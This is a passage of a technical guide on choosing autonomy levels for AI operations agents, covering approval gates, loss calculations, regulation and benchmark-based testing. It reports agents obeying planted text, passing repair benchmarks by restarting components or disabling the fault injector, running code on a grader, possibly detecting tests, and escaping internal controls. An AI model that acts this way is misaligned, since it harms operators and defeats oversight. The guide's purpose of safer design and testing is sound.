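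**Gates that ignore the agent's reasons** check only the proposed action and the state of the system, which they read directly. The agent's explanation may be a better-written version of the attacker's argument. Shah proposes a simple policy that allows reading, requires approval for changes, and blocks free-form commands and changes to access rights. This policy works even if nobody has noticed the planted text. A gate that uses a second language model to judge the explanation can be misled by the same text. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which the model only extracts facts, such as the target release, and fixed rules make the decision.

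The person who approves a change should see both the reasons for it and where those reasons came from. Most engineers would stop if they read "The advice to install 2.38 appears only in text submitted by a customer."

Separating agents by privilege is another structural defence. *Twin Agent* (2026) reports that its design reduced successful attacks on a standard benchmark from 41.5% to 0.1%, while the overall share of tasks completed stayed at about 62%. However, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model, but the design does not rely on the model recognising an attack.

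**Withdrawing execute tools after suspicious evidence** matters most for a controller, because nobody is monitoring it as it works. Models in *LogJack* sometimes detected planted text and still issued dangerous commands, so software should withdraw the agent's execute tools for the rest of the incident once the agent or a filter reports such text. An outsider could abuse this rule by planting obviously suspicious text to disable the controller during an outage. The on-call engineer would then have to take over, so the rule is safe only if one is available.

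## Choosing a level for each kind of action

The table sets out the four levels side by side, with the failure that does most of the damage at each.

| Level | Permission | Dominant failure | Who notices it | How far it spreads | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Find and summarise records | Outdated or incomplete summary | The engineer, if she opens the links | To the reader, and to any change she makes because of it | Link and date every claim |
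| Analyst | Choose and run read-only queries | Convincing account of the wrong cause | An engineer who checks the evidence, or a team called out for nothing | To every team that acts on the report | Show evidence for and against; stop when it runs out |
| Planner-executor | Draft changes; apply them after approval | Wrong change at the wrong time | Gates and reviewer beforehand, monitoring software afterwards | To the canary, or to every target if there is none | Independent gates, a readable proposal and a tested rollback |
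| Closed-loop controller | Apply changes within an action envelope | Wrong action, repeated | Independent monitors, or nobody until an audit | To everything the envelope covers | Narrow envelope, automatic rollback and a stop button |

Organisations usually buy and approve an agent as a whole product, but it makes more sense to set an autonomy level for each kind of action, because the harm an agent can do depends on the action. The shop's agent might briefly delay a few customers by restarting the wrong checkout server, whereas the shop may lose its order records if the agent deletes the wrong storage volume. A single level for both would either hold up low-risk restarts or let deletions go ahead without review.

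### One agent, several levels

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes such an arrangement for the systems that build, test and release the company's own code. One agent investigates incidents by itself. Its most frequent fix is a code change, which an engineer reviews, merges and deploys. When machines may need to come out of service, the agent only tells the engineers. A separate agent automatically turns feature flags up or down as a new release goes out.

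In one incident, an agent diagnosed the problem and checked the fix, but a person made the change. A colleague told the engineer on call one evening that about 44 tests were not running. The agent found that they had disappeared that morning, when a feature flag came on, and reported that the flag was safe to turn off. The engineer asked the colleague to turn it off, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate had returned to normal.

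A weakness of this arrangement is that the agent that controls the flags runs with the permissions of the engineer who built it, which may extend well beyond flags. Setting a level for each kind of action works only if credentials enforce those levels, so the credential an agent uses to restart servers on its own must not also let it change firewall rules.

Zheng and colleagues explain why ExxonMobil held two systems one level below what they were capable of. The data engineering agent can start jobs that fill in missing data, but people supervise the agent because a badly judged job can corrupt other systems that use the data. Its results are easy to check against the original records, and people can reverse its repairs. The other system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It may only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record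 and a wrongly sized piece of equipment cannot be replaced once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues expect to give individual workflows more freedom as software becomes able to check them, which amounts to setting the level by action.

Bilal and colleagues reach a similar policy for networks, with broad permission to read, narrow permission to change anything, and closed loops only for low-impact actions that software can verify well.

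### A comparison with assumed numbers

A short calculation shows how the harm of a wrong action affects the choice. For each incident,

expected loss = minutes to mitigate + chance of a wrong action × H

H is the harm of a wrong action, measured in minutes of the original incident. If a mistake would be as bad as five more hours of slow checkout, H is 300. The times and chances below are assumptions chosen to show the method. Even the copilot has a small chance of leading to a wrong action, because an engineer may act on a bad summary.

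| Level | Minutes to mitigate | Chance of a wrong action | Loss if H = 100 | Loss if H = 700 | Loss if H = 1,500 | Loss if H = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 36 | 0.5% | 36.5 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 51 |
| Analyst | 25 | 1% | 26 | 32 | 40 | 55 |
| Planner-executor | 15 | 2% | 17 | 29 | 45 | 75 |
| Closed-loop controller | 5 | 4% | 9 | 33 | 65 | 125 |

The closed loop has the lowest loss at H = 100, the planner-executor at 700, the analyst at 1,500 and the copilot at 3,000. To find where one level overtakes the next, divide the minutes that the higher level saves by the risk it adds:

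- Closed loop against planner-executor: (15 − 5) / (0.04 − 0.02) = 500
- Planner-executor against analyst: (25 − 15) / (0.02 − 0.01) = 1,000
- Analyst against copilot: (36 − 25) / (0.01 − 0.005) = 2,200

On these assumptions, the closed loop is best when a wrong action loses less than 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. The planner-executor is best from 500 to 1,000 minutes, the analyst from 1,000 to 2,200, and the copilot above that.

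The result depends heavily on how many wrong actions the reviewer catches. The table assumes that approval halves the chance of a wrong action, from 4% to 2%. Suppose instead that a tired engineer approves nearly everything, as most of the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment did, and lowers the chance only to 3.9%. The planner-executor's loss becomes 15 + 0.039H. The closed loop beats it up to H = 10,000 and the analyst beats it from about H = 345 upwards, so it is never the best choice. The closed loop is now best up to about H = 667, and the analyst from there to 2,200. An approval step that catches almost nothing delays minor actions and does little to prevent serious mistakes, so the team should either fix the review or stop relying on it.

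Real figures for the table are hard to get. A team can take the minutes from its incident records, but it will have few wrong actions to count, and none for an agent it has not yet tested. H is a judgement, and the impact term in the change risk score is a reasonable place to start, as long as the estimate includes the time people need to notice the mistake.

### What an average hides

Averages treat one disaster and many small delays as interchangeable. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong actions cost 50 minutes each, and the hundredth costs 40,000 minutes, or about four weeks. The average is

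H = 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 40,000 = 449.5

This is below 500, so the closed loop has the lower expected loss, at 23 minutes against the planner-executor's 24. But choosing it to save one minute doubles the organisation's chance of a four-week outage, from 1 in 5,000 incidents to 1 in 2,500. A small company might not survive such an outage, even if the controller had shortened many earlier incidents.

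The team may not know that the disaster is possible. If it has seen only ordinary mistakes, it will set H at 50 and choose the closed loop. It should therefore consider the worst plausible result separately from the average, and not let an agent act alone where the organisation could not withstand that result.

The calculation also treats each incident as separate, although copies of one controller tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the shop runs checkout in 20 regions, each with its own copy, and the same fault appears in all of them. If each copy has a 4% chance of taking a wrong action, the average is 0.8 wrong actions, whether or not the errors are linked. If the errors are independent, one or two regions may fail while the others carry their traffic. If the errors come from an outdated rule that every copy shares, there is a 4% chance that all 20 regions fail together. The harm is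 then far more than 20 times that of losing one region, because no region is left to serve customers.

Twenty engineers could also share a misconception, but they would rarely all act on it in the same minute. The shop can get some of that protection by having the controller act in one region and wait for the result before acting in the next. A limit on the total number of actions by all the copies also helps.

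### Four actions

The table applies the assumed times and chances to four common actions. The values of H are rough guesses for the shop, and another organisation's could be ten times higher or lower.

| Action | Assumed H | Copilot | Analyst | Planner-executor | Closed loop | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one stateless server | 10 | 36.1 | 25.1 | 15.2 | 5.4 | Closed-loop controller |
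| Roll back a feature flag | 60 | 36.3 | 25.6 | 16.2 | 7.4 | Closed-loop controller, for tested flags |
| Change a firewall rule | 800 | 40 | 33 | 31 | 37 | Planner-executor |
| Delete a storage volume | 10,000 | 86 | 125 | 215 | 405 | Copilot |

**Restarting a stateless server.** A stateless server keeps no data of its own, so a needless restart does little more than interrupt a few requests. H is low only while the other servers have spare capacity, so the action envelope limits how many can be out of service at once. H is also higher if the server is no longer stateless, for example because someone has started storing customers' shopping baskets in its memory, which a restart would erase.

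**Rolling back a feature flag.** Turning a flag off or back on usually takes seconds, but the old code behind it may fail. If nobody has run that code for six months, it may no longer work with the rest of the service, or may be unable to read data that the new code has written. The shop could keep a list of flags that engineers have recently switched off and on again under real traffic. The controller could then turn off the listed flags without approval, but would need approval for any others.

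**Changing a firewall rule.** The expected losses are only a few minutes apart, so the kind of mistake is a better guide than a guess at H. A rule that is too strict blocks traffic and soon raises an alert, although it may also lock out the engineers who would repair it. If the rule is too loose, checkout stays fast and the recovery check passes, so no alert is raised even though the payment database is open to the internet. Nobody can take back customer data once it has leaked, and that harm can't really be measured in minutes. Firewall changes should therefore need approval as well as an invariant check.

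One firewall change that could suit a controller is blocking a single attacking address for ten minutes and then lifting the block automatically. The organization would have to exempt its own addresses and its partners', because otherwise an attacker could fake a partner's address and cause the controller to block that partner.

**Deleting a storage volume.** A team rarely needs to delete a volume quickly during an incident, because it can usually deal with a full disk by adding space. The agent can still list volumes that look unused, with their contents and last-used dates, and leave the deletion to a person.

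An undo period changes the figures. Suppose the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, as Railway now does, and a mistake that people catch in time costs 60 minutes. If they miss one mistake in 20 until it is too late, then

H = 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 557

That falls within the planner-executor's range. But the average hides a permanent loss, and 48 hours may be too short for some data. If only the accounts department uses a volume, and only at the end of each month, its loss may go unnoticed for weeks. The undo period has to be longer than people take to notice a loss.

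### Should an agent respond first?

The strongest argument for giving agents more authority is the harm that waiting for a person can cause. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should answer every alert and page an engineer only when they encounter something new. He is building a product to do this, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

Tane argues that teams set their alert thresholds high because any alert may wake somebody, so they ignore weak signals, such as the slowest responses getting 3% slower, until these grow into outages. An agent can easily check thousands of such signals. He also sees slow investigation as the limit on how much a team can release, because coding agents now change software faster than people can work out what broke.

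Results at Anthropic support part of this. Its agent posts a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it identifies the root cause within four minutes. Some of those incidents start late in the evening, when an engineer would otherwise have to get to a laptop to start investigating. However, Anthropic is describing its own product and doesn't report how often the analyses are wrong.

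Automatic repair of simple faults is older than language models. LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026) attributes slow responses to the manual work of piecing data together. It notes that Facebook has rebooted servers automatically for years and suggests doing the same for memory leaks. That advice is riskier, because repeated restarts can hide a leak until traffic grows.

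Delay in reaching an engineer favors the closed loop. Suppose it takes ten minutes longer to reach one at night. Under the assumed numbers, the three levels that need an engineer would take 46, 35 and 25 minutes, while the closed loop would still take 5. It would be 20 minutes faster than the planner-executor for the same added risk, so its expected loss would be lower up to H = 1,000 instead of 500. For an action with H = 700, the closed loop's expected loss would be 33 minutes and the planner-executor's 39.

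But a wrong action at night also does more harm, because fewer people are awake to notice it. If H rises from 700 to 1,100, the losses are 49 minutes for the closed-loop controller, 47 for the planner-executor and 46 for the analyst, so the controller no longer has an advantage. A team that wants a controller mainly for the night shift should estimate H for that shift too.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied to Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He regards an on-call agent as a control system, like the automation in an aircraft. A control system must be complex to handle many different situations, but that complexity makes the whole system harder for people to understand when it reaches a state the automation cannot handle. His examples include the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

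Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many incidents. He worries about an incident that they try to fix but can't, making it worse before an engineer joins. The engineers must then understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still acting. He doubts that better models will help, because an agent may pursue its goal in ways no colleague would. He notes that agents caused security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face by using previously unknown software flaws to get past internal controls.

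Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, and he doesn't estimate how often it will happen. But it does show the weakest part of Tane's plan, which depends on the agent recognising that an incident is new. Agents in the analyst benchmarks often named a cause without sound evidence, so there is little reason to count on them to do this. Hochstein is in effect arguing that H in the calculation is not fixed, because every failed repair leaves the engineer more to sort out.

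Tane's and Hochstein's positions are closer than they look, because Hochstein's scenario requires an agent that can change the system without approval. Tane wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, which is roughly a planner-executor's work. He suggests starting with an analyst. A team gives an agent read access for its noisiest alert, has it post its findings before any engineer looks, and counts for two weeks how often the engineers conclude something the agent did not.

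An agent can investigate first at little risk, even where it may not act. Where it may act, the timing of the page to an engineer matters. Suppose a controller waits ten minutes after each repair to check whether it worked, and the engineer needs another ten to get online. If the page goes out after the first failed repair, she starts work 20 minutes into the incident with one change to understand. Waiting until the third failure delays her start to 40 minutes and leaves her three changes to understand. A program outside the agent should send the page, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's assessment of its own progress.

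### Rules from outside the organisation

Law and official guidance limit the choice for some organisations.

The EU AI Act classifies systems by purpose, whatever their level of autonomy. Its high-risk uses include AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow effective human oversight, including a way to stop them. Both the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them have duties. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law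 firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines.

Most operations agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category. Under the draft, as McCann FitzGerald summarise it, a system in critical infrastructure counts only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and its operator is a "critical entity", a status that national authorities assign. AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data centre is high-risk, but AI that manages trouble tickets, optimises a network or works only on cybersecurity is not, and neither is the shop's agent for checkout. Data-centre cooling is less clear. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by another firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes a second route, in which a system qualifies if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, even if safety was never its purpose. A critical entity should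 take legal advice before it lets an agent adjust the cooling.

Choosing a lower level may not avoid the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Act exempts some listed systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that form part of agentic AI systems from that exemption, and do not count a specific recommendation as preparatory. A read-only agent that recommends how to respond to a data-centre fire alarm could therefore be high-risk, while a controller that restarts web servers is not. The guidelines interpret the Act and are not law. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

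Financial firms have had stricter rules on changes for longer. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation, has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment institutions and most other regulated financial firms. It covers their IT in general, so it applies to changes made by agents as well as engineers. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes in a controlled way. Supplementary regulation 2024/1774 also requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or implement it.

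A planner-executor fits these rules fairly easily, because the agent requests a change and a person approves it. A bank using a closed-loop controller would have to show that its advance approval of the action envelope covers each restart, and its supervisor might disagree. The bank remains responsible even if it buys the agent from a vendor. DORA does not cover an ordinary online shop, but it does cover a licensed payment institution that handles the shop's payments.

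Government guidance reaches more organisations but does not bind them. In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. The principles are for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and call for human oversight and fail-safes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is broader. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, including those who build, sell or run agents.

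The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to classify each action by its likely impact, probability and reversibility. They want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as system resets, traffic leaving the network, and deletion of critical records. A person should also review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies would accept approval by several agents, but this gives weaker protection if all the agents read the same misleading evidence.

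This advice matches the levels suggested above for firewall rules and storage volumes. The match is less certain for restarts, because the agencies do not say how large a "system reset" has to be. They probably did not mean restarting one of ten identical servers, but a team that follows the guidance should write down why it treats such a restart differently from a system reset.

Any assessment of reversibility also has to include effects on other people. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a case in which an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The same can happen in operations when an agent frees capacity by cancelling another team's job.

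The six agencies also advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Tane's plan partly conflicts with this, because his agent decides whether an incident is new enough to need a person. A team could follow both by setting the list of permitted actions in advance and letting the agent page somebody earlier than the rules require, but never later.

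## Testing an agent before raising its level, and when to lower it

The right level for an action depends on how often the agent gets that action wrong. The comparison of levels used assumed error rates, which a team can replace with measurements by testing the agent. The team also has to know which claims each test supports, because an agent can diagnose a hundred past incidents correctly without ever having restarted a server.

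### Six tests and what each can prove

Bilal et al. and Zhao et al. each arrange tests by how closely they resemble real operations. Their combined lists give six tests, which a team can run in this order, starting with those that put nothing at risk.

| Test | What the agent does | What a pass supports | What stays unknown | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Answers questions about logs or settings it is given | It can read operational records | Whether it can find the evidence itself | E1 |
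| Replay of past incidents | Queries saved telemetry | It chooses useful queries and stops at the right time | What its actions would do | E2 |
| Sandbox | Changes a copy or simulation of the system | Its changes pass the gates, and it can undo them | How it copes with a running system | E1 |
| Live testbed | Repairs a running system that testers have broken | It copes with changing readings and failing tools | Whether real faults resemble the testers' faults | E1 |
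| Shadow running | Investigates live alerts without write access | Its proposals suit current incidents | Whether the proposals would have worked | E3 |
| Canary in production | Takes a few reversible actions on a small part of the live service | Those actions help and do little harm at that scale | Other actions, larger scale, rare conditions | E4, with a controlled comparison |

The last column uses Zhao and colleagues' grades for published evidence. E0 is for untested designs, E1 for benchmarks, including those with artificial faults, and E2 for replays of real incidents. E3 means people have used the system or run it in shadow mode. Only E4, a controlled production comparison that measures both recovery and harm, establishes whether the system improved outcomes. The grades don't rise steadily down the table because tests in sandboxes and testbeds usually use artificial faults and so get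 E1, even though the agent does more in them than in a replay.

Zhao and colleagues add the rule that no claim about an agent may go beyond the highest test it has passed. If the shop's agent names the right cause in 95% of replayed incidents, the shop can say that it diagnoses past incidents well, but not yet that it restores checkout, because the replay didn't restart anything. The rule also applies to each component separately. In RCACopilot, a diagnosis system that both surveys discuss, the software that collects data has a longer production record than the language model that interprets it, and that longer record is not evidence that the model's diagnoses are correct.

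Teams still need the earlier tests after moving on to later ones. A canary might include 50 restarts in a quiet month, none with missing telemetry, whereas a replay can include as many cases of missing telemetry as the team likes. Bilal and colleagues recommend variants with missing, late or contradictory readings and outdated runbooks. An agent should become more cautious in these conditions. If it acts more freely, the test is probably too lenient.

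Replays have their own weakness because incidents recur. If the shop tunes its agent on a payment failure from March and tests it on a near-copy from April, the score mostly measures memory. Bilal and colleagues advise splitting the incidents by date, removing duplicates and reporting how much overlap remains.

In shadow running, the organization compares the agent's proposals with what its engineers did. It should hide the proposals until each incident is over, because engineers who see them first may follow them. Even then, the comparison does not show who was right. If the agent proposes a restart and the engineer turns off a feature flag instead, nobody finds out what the restart would have done.

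### Measuring rollback

An agent with execute tools has to notice when a change goes wrong and undo it. Bilal and colleagues give an example of a test for this, in which the agent edits an access list, the rules that determine which traffic a network device lets through. The agent applies the edit 40 times in an emulated network. In 20 runs the testers plant a fault that makes the canary harmful, and in the other 20 the canary is healthy. The agent can make at most 12 read calls in each run, and a rollback has to restore the network within 60 seconds.

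Suppose the agent rolls back 18 of the 20 harmful canaries and 2 of the 20 healthy ones:

- Recall, the share of harmful canaries it catches, is 18/20 = 0.90.
- The false rollback rate is 2/20 = 0.10.

The overall rollback rate, 20 out of 40, doesn't by itself show whether the agent can distinguish harmful canaries from healthy ones. An agent that rolled back ten of each would have the same rate but do no better than chance. The testers should also record whether each rollback finished and how long the slowest ones took.

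Twenty harmful cases are too few for a precise result. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 0.70 to 0.97, so the agent might miss three harmful changes in every ten. Catching 180 out of 200 would give the same recall with an interval of 0.85 to 0.93. All 40 runs also use the same edit, so they provide little evidence of how the agent would handle a faulty payment release.

Harmful changes are much rarer in real work than in this test. Suppose 50 of the shop's next 1,000 changes are harmful. At the measured rates, the agent catches 45 of them and misses 5, but it also undoes 95 of the 950 healthy changes, so about two-thirds of its 140 rollbacks are unnecessary. If its true recall is 0.70, it misses 15 harmful changes instead of 5. A team that sees mostly unnecessary rollbacks may be tempted to make the trigger less sensitive, which would let more harmful changes through.

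### What a clean record can hide

Testers cause harm on purpose in a rollback test, so a few dozen runs give them cases to count. But harmful actions that the agent chooses itself may be so rare that none occur during a test.

Suppose the shop's agent completes 300 test runs without a harmful action. If each action has a chance p of doing harm, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

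(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

At a harm rate of 1%, an agent that acts 2,000 times a year would take 20 harmful actions. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean runs are too few to show that. An agent with a true rate of 0.1%, or two harmful actions a year, would pass the same 300-run test about 74% of the time.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limit, so the shop can divide 3 by the rate it would accept to find how many clean runs it needs. To be confident of no more than one harmful action a year on average, or 0.05%, it needs about 6,000. The runs also have to differ from one another. Ten incidents repeated 30 times each give 300 runs, but they mostly show how the agent handles those ten incidents.

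Because of this, Bilal and colleagues want rare harm reported as a count together with the number of opportunities for it, never as zero risk. Gates are easier to test than agents because the team can send a thousand harmful proposals straight to the gate and count how many get through, without waiting for the agent to make a mistake. This measures protection only against the kinds of harm the testers thought of.

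### Benchmarks that include repair

Most public benchmarks for operations agents stop at diagnosis, but two older ones, AIOpsLab and ITBench, also test repair. According to *RIVA* (2026), Microsoft Research's AIOpsLab deploys microservice applications, injects faults, generates user traffic and provides the resulting telemetry. Its tasks cover detection, localisation, diagnosis and repair. IBM's ITBench covers security compliance and cloud spending as well as reliability.

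A repair score depends on what the test software accepts as a repair. Fu, Drabla and colleagues compared these checks when designing a newer benchmark (*Incident-Arena*, 2026). The table also includes SREGym, another newer benchmark.

| Benchmark | What counts as a successful repair |
|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up afterwards |
| ITBench | The alert has cleared |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy |
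| Incident-Arena | The service performs normally under continuing traffic, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data intact |

An agent can easily pass the first two checks without fixing anything, which is how STRATUS could pass eight ITBench problems by restarting components. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both older benchmarks, the agent can also find the program that injects the fault and switch it off. Doing so would pass the test but wouldn't help in a real incident.

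ITBench's first results are out of date. An early version of the paper reported that agents resolved 13.8% of the reliability scenarios, and the published version of *ITBench* put the figure at 11.4%. Newer scores come from ITBench-AA, which tests only diagnosis, using saved snapshots of incidents. The testing company Artificial Analysis and IBM launched it in May 2026 with a Hugging Face post that reported a top score of 47%. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first, with 56.2%. ITBench-AA scores can support a claim about an analyst, but not about an agent that makes changes.

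To test repair, Clark and colleagues ran 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench with their own stricter checks. STRATUS, the agent with the undo mechanism, repaired 83.3% of them using Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the testers added brief, unrelated disturbances, its rate fell to 68.6%. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads, it repaired 59.0% without the disturbances and 30.8% with them.

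Claude Code, a programming agent running the same model, repaired about three-quarters of those 13 problems in both conditions. The software around a model can matter as much as the model, so a team should test the complete agent it plans to use. The agents in SREGym repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had diagnosed wrongly, either because a familiar fix happened to work or because they kept trying. A good repair score is therefore weak evidence of good diagnosis.

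Incident-Arena has only 20 tasks, but its checks come closest to what an operations team needs. Each task runs a realistic business application under continuous traffic, and the agent has one hour and limited permissions. The test software monitors the service for three more minutes after the agent finishes. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials with ten models. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 64.3% of its trials at its best setting. Of the 1,948 failures they examined, 448 involved the agent changing a setting that the task did not permit. In 782, the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. Some trials failed in both ways.

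In 1,638 trials the agent made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of those trials still failed. About half failed only because the service had not recovered, for example because a queue was still draining or the fault had left duplicate records. Nearly all the others failed a safety check. In 38 trials, the agent corrected the limit on database connections and later raised it too far. A team can check in a sandbox whether its agent waits for the service to recover and then leaves a working repair alone.

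Incident-Arena trials with GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $3.28 each in model charges. At that price, 6,000 runs would cost about $20,000. Many companies could afford that, but finding 6,000 sufficiently different incidents is much harder.

People remain well ahead of automated systems in at least one area, database repair. In DBA-Bench, a benchmark cited by Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. A team running its own tests should also give them to its engineers, because an agent's 64% pass rate is hard to interpret without theirs for comparison.

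Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Fu and colleagues removed obvious clues from their instructions but cannot rule this out. In an earlier version of one of their tasks, an agent used a flaw in the test environment to run its own code on the machine that graded it. Testers should therefore keep the grading software on a system the agent cannot reach.

All these benchmarks start with a fault and end with a repair, but a closed-loop controller works for months. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) has an agent operate a live system continuously, with overlapping faults, some introduced by new software releases. This comes closer to testing long-run stability, which is how Bilal and colleagues would judge a controller.

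### How little published evidence there is

The two surveys counted different numbers of systems at each level, but both found little evidence about agents that act. Only two of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited had write authority. One, Nissist, had a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and the other, STRATUS, had only benchmark results. Twelve of the 22 had E3 evidence, mostly about advice or investigation, and none had a controlled production outcome. The only such result in the review is for Narya, which contains no language model.

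Bilal and colleagues found 13 systems. The one copilot and five of the seven analysts had a connection to real production work, but only one of the five planner-executors did. The other four planner-executors had run only in controlled settings, and nobody had tested any of the five through the whole chain to rollback.

The counts differ partly because Bilal and colleagues include communication networks, while Zhao and colleagues cover only software services. The surveys also classify the same work differently. Xpert, which suggests the next diagnostic query to an engineer, is a copilot for Zhao and colleagues and an analyst for Bilal and colleagues. They split the same way on RCACopilot, which follows a fixed procedure to collect its data. OpenRCA counts as a system in one survey and a benchmark in the other. Neither total is a complete count, and Bilal and colleagues say that nobody independently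 repeated their screening and coding.

Companies have more experience than these counts suggest, but they publish little of it. Bilal and colleagues note that some company systems appear only in engineering reports or product documents, or nowhere at all. Google's AI Operator and the Azure network system that Malik describes are not among Zhao and colleagues' 22 systems. Both companies describe their designs in detail, but they give neither counts of attempted and harmful actions nor a controlled comparison with incidents handled without the agent.

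Malik reports no critical incidents, but what a reader can conclude from that depends on how many repairs his agents carried out. No incidents in 300 repairs would be compatible with a critical incident rate of 1%, and none in 30,000 with a rate of 0.01%. The lack of published figures doesn't mean the agents are unsafe. A prospective customer can ask a vendor for the number of actions, the number that did harm or needed undoing, and the comparison behind any claimed improvement.

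### Raising a level at Google and Microsoft

Google bases an agent's promotion on past incidents for which it knows the right response. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it sorts these responses into three classes. Software labels the "Bronze" incidents using simple rules. Software also produces the "Silver" labels, but Google checks their reliability against "Gold" labels, which human experts have verified. Google regularly selects different kinds of incident for experts to review so that the Gold set stays varied.

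A wrong label makes a correct agent look mistaken. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time, but 10% of the labels are wrong. If the agent's errors are unrelated to the label errors, and its wrong answers never match wrong labels, the agent will match the labels only 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time. The team might then hold back a good agent. It might also promote a bad one if the agent and the labelling software make the same mistakes.

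Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and fixed rules grade the proposed repair. The repair counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, including the program and version. "Roll back the release" would fail because it omits the program and version.

Agents that change live systems at first need human approval for each action. Google lets them act alone only in specific, well-defined situations, after sustained and statistically significant success on the Gold incidents. Google does not publish the success rate or the number of incidents it requires.

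The nightly tests are a form of replay, so by Zhao and colleagues' rule they can show only that an agent chooses what an expert would choose. Evidence that the choice works has to come from the period of supervised action. The labels may also carry some automation bias. When an engineer declares an incident over, the system suggests what the repair was, and she can accept, change or reject the suggestion, but accepting is easiest at the end of a long night.

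Malik bases an agent's promotion on five measures: success rate, time to resolve an incident, the share of actions that were unnecessary or wrong, how often rollbacks occur, and how often people override the agent. The agent has to keep meeting a threshold on every measure for a minimum period. He doesn't give the thresholds or the period.

Low override and rollback rates can mean that the agent is reliable and its changes are sound. But overrides may also be rare because tired engineers approve everything, and rollbacks because the agent fails to notice harmful changes. Before relying on either rate, the team can plant a few harmful proposals and faulty canaries in a test environment, then count how many of the proposals the engineers catch and how many of the canaries the agent catches.

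Zhao and colleagues suggest six questions for the review before a promotion:

1. Which components and time periods does each of the agent's claims refer to?
2. Which tools can it call?
3. Which of those calls change something?
4. How does it express uncertainty or decline to answer?
5. What confirms recovery, and what triggers a rollback?
6. Which test supports the authority requested?

They want the answers to be machine-readable where possible, because permissions and tools change more often than the agent's instructions. The shop could then compare the answers with the live settings every day.

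### When to lower a level

A promotion is valid only for the agent and conditions that the team tested. Zhao and colleagues treat promotion as reversible and would return an agent to shadow running if its unsupported actions increase or its telemetry changes. The table applies this approach to the shop.

| Trigger | Why the old evidence may no longer hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions | The agent may choose differently on the same evidence | Keep the new version in shadow until it passes the earlier tests |
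| Changed tool or permission | The same call may now do more | Repeat the permission inventory, sandbox test and rollback test |
| Changed telemetry | The agent may miss or misread a signal | Return to shadow running; replay incidents with the new data |
| Rising overrides | Engineers are catching mistakes that the tests missed | Require approval for that action; review the overridden cases |
| Rising rollbacks | Proposals may be worse, or detection may be better | Require approval; count harmful and healthy changes separately |
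| A harmful action | The estimated harm rate may be too low | Withdraw the tool; add the case to the tests |

A new model is the easiest trigger to miss, because a vendor can update a model without changing its name. The shop should ask for a fixed version and record which version handled each incident. It should take both steps even when the new model is stronger, since better average results can hide new mistakes on the few actions the agent may take alone.

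The team needs a threshold for overrides and rollbacks that ignores ordinary variation. Suppose engineers normally override 5% of the agent's proposals, and one week they override 6 out of 40, or 15%. If the true rate were still 5%, six or more overrides would occur in only about 1.4% of such weeks, which is unusual enough to require approval while somebody investigates. Three overrides would not be unusual enough, because at least that many would occur in about a third of such weeks.

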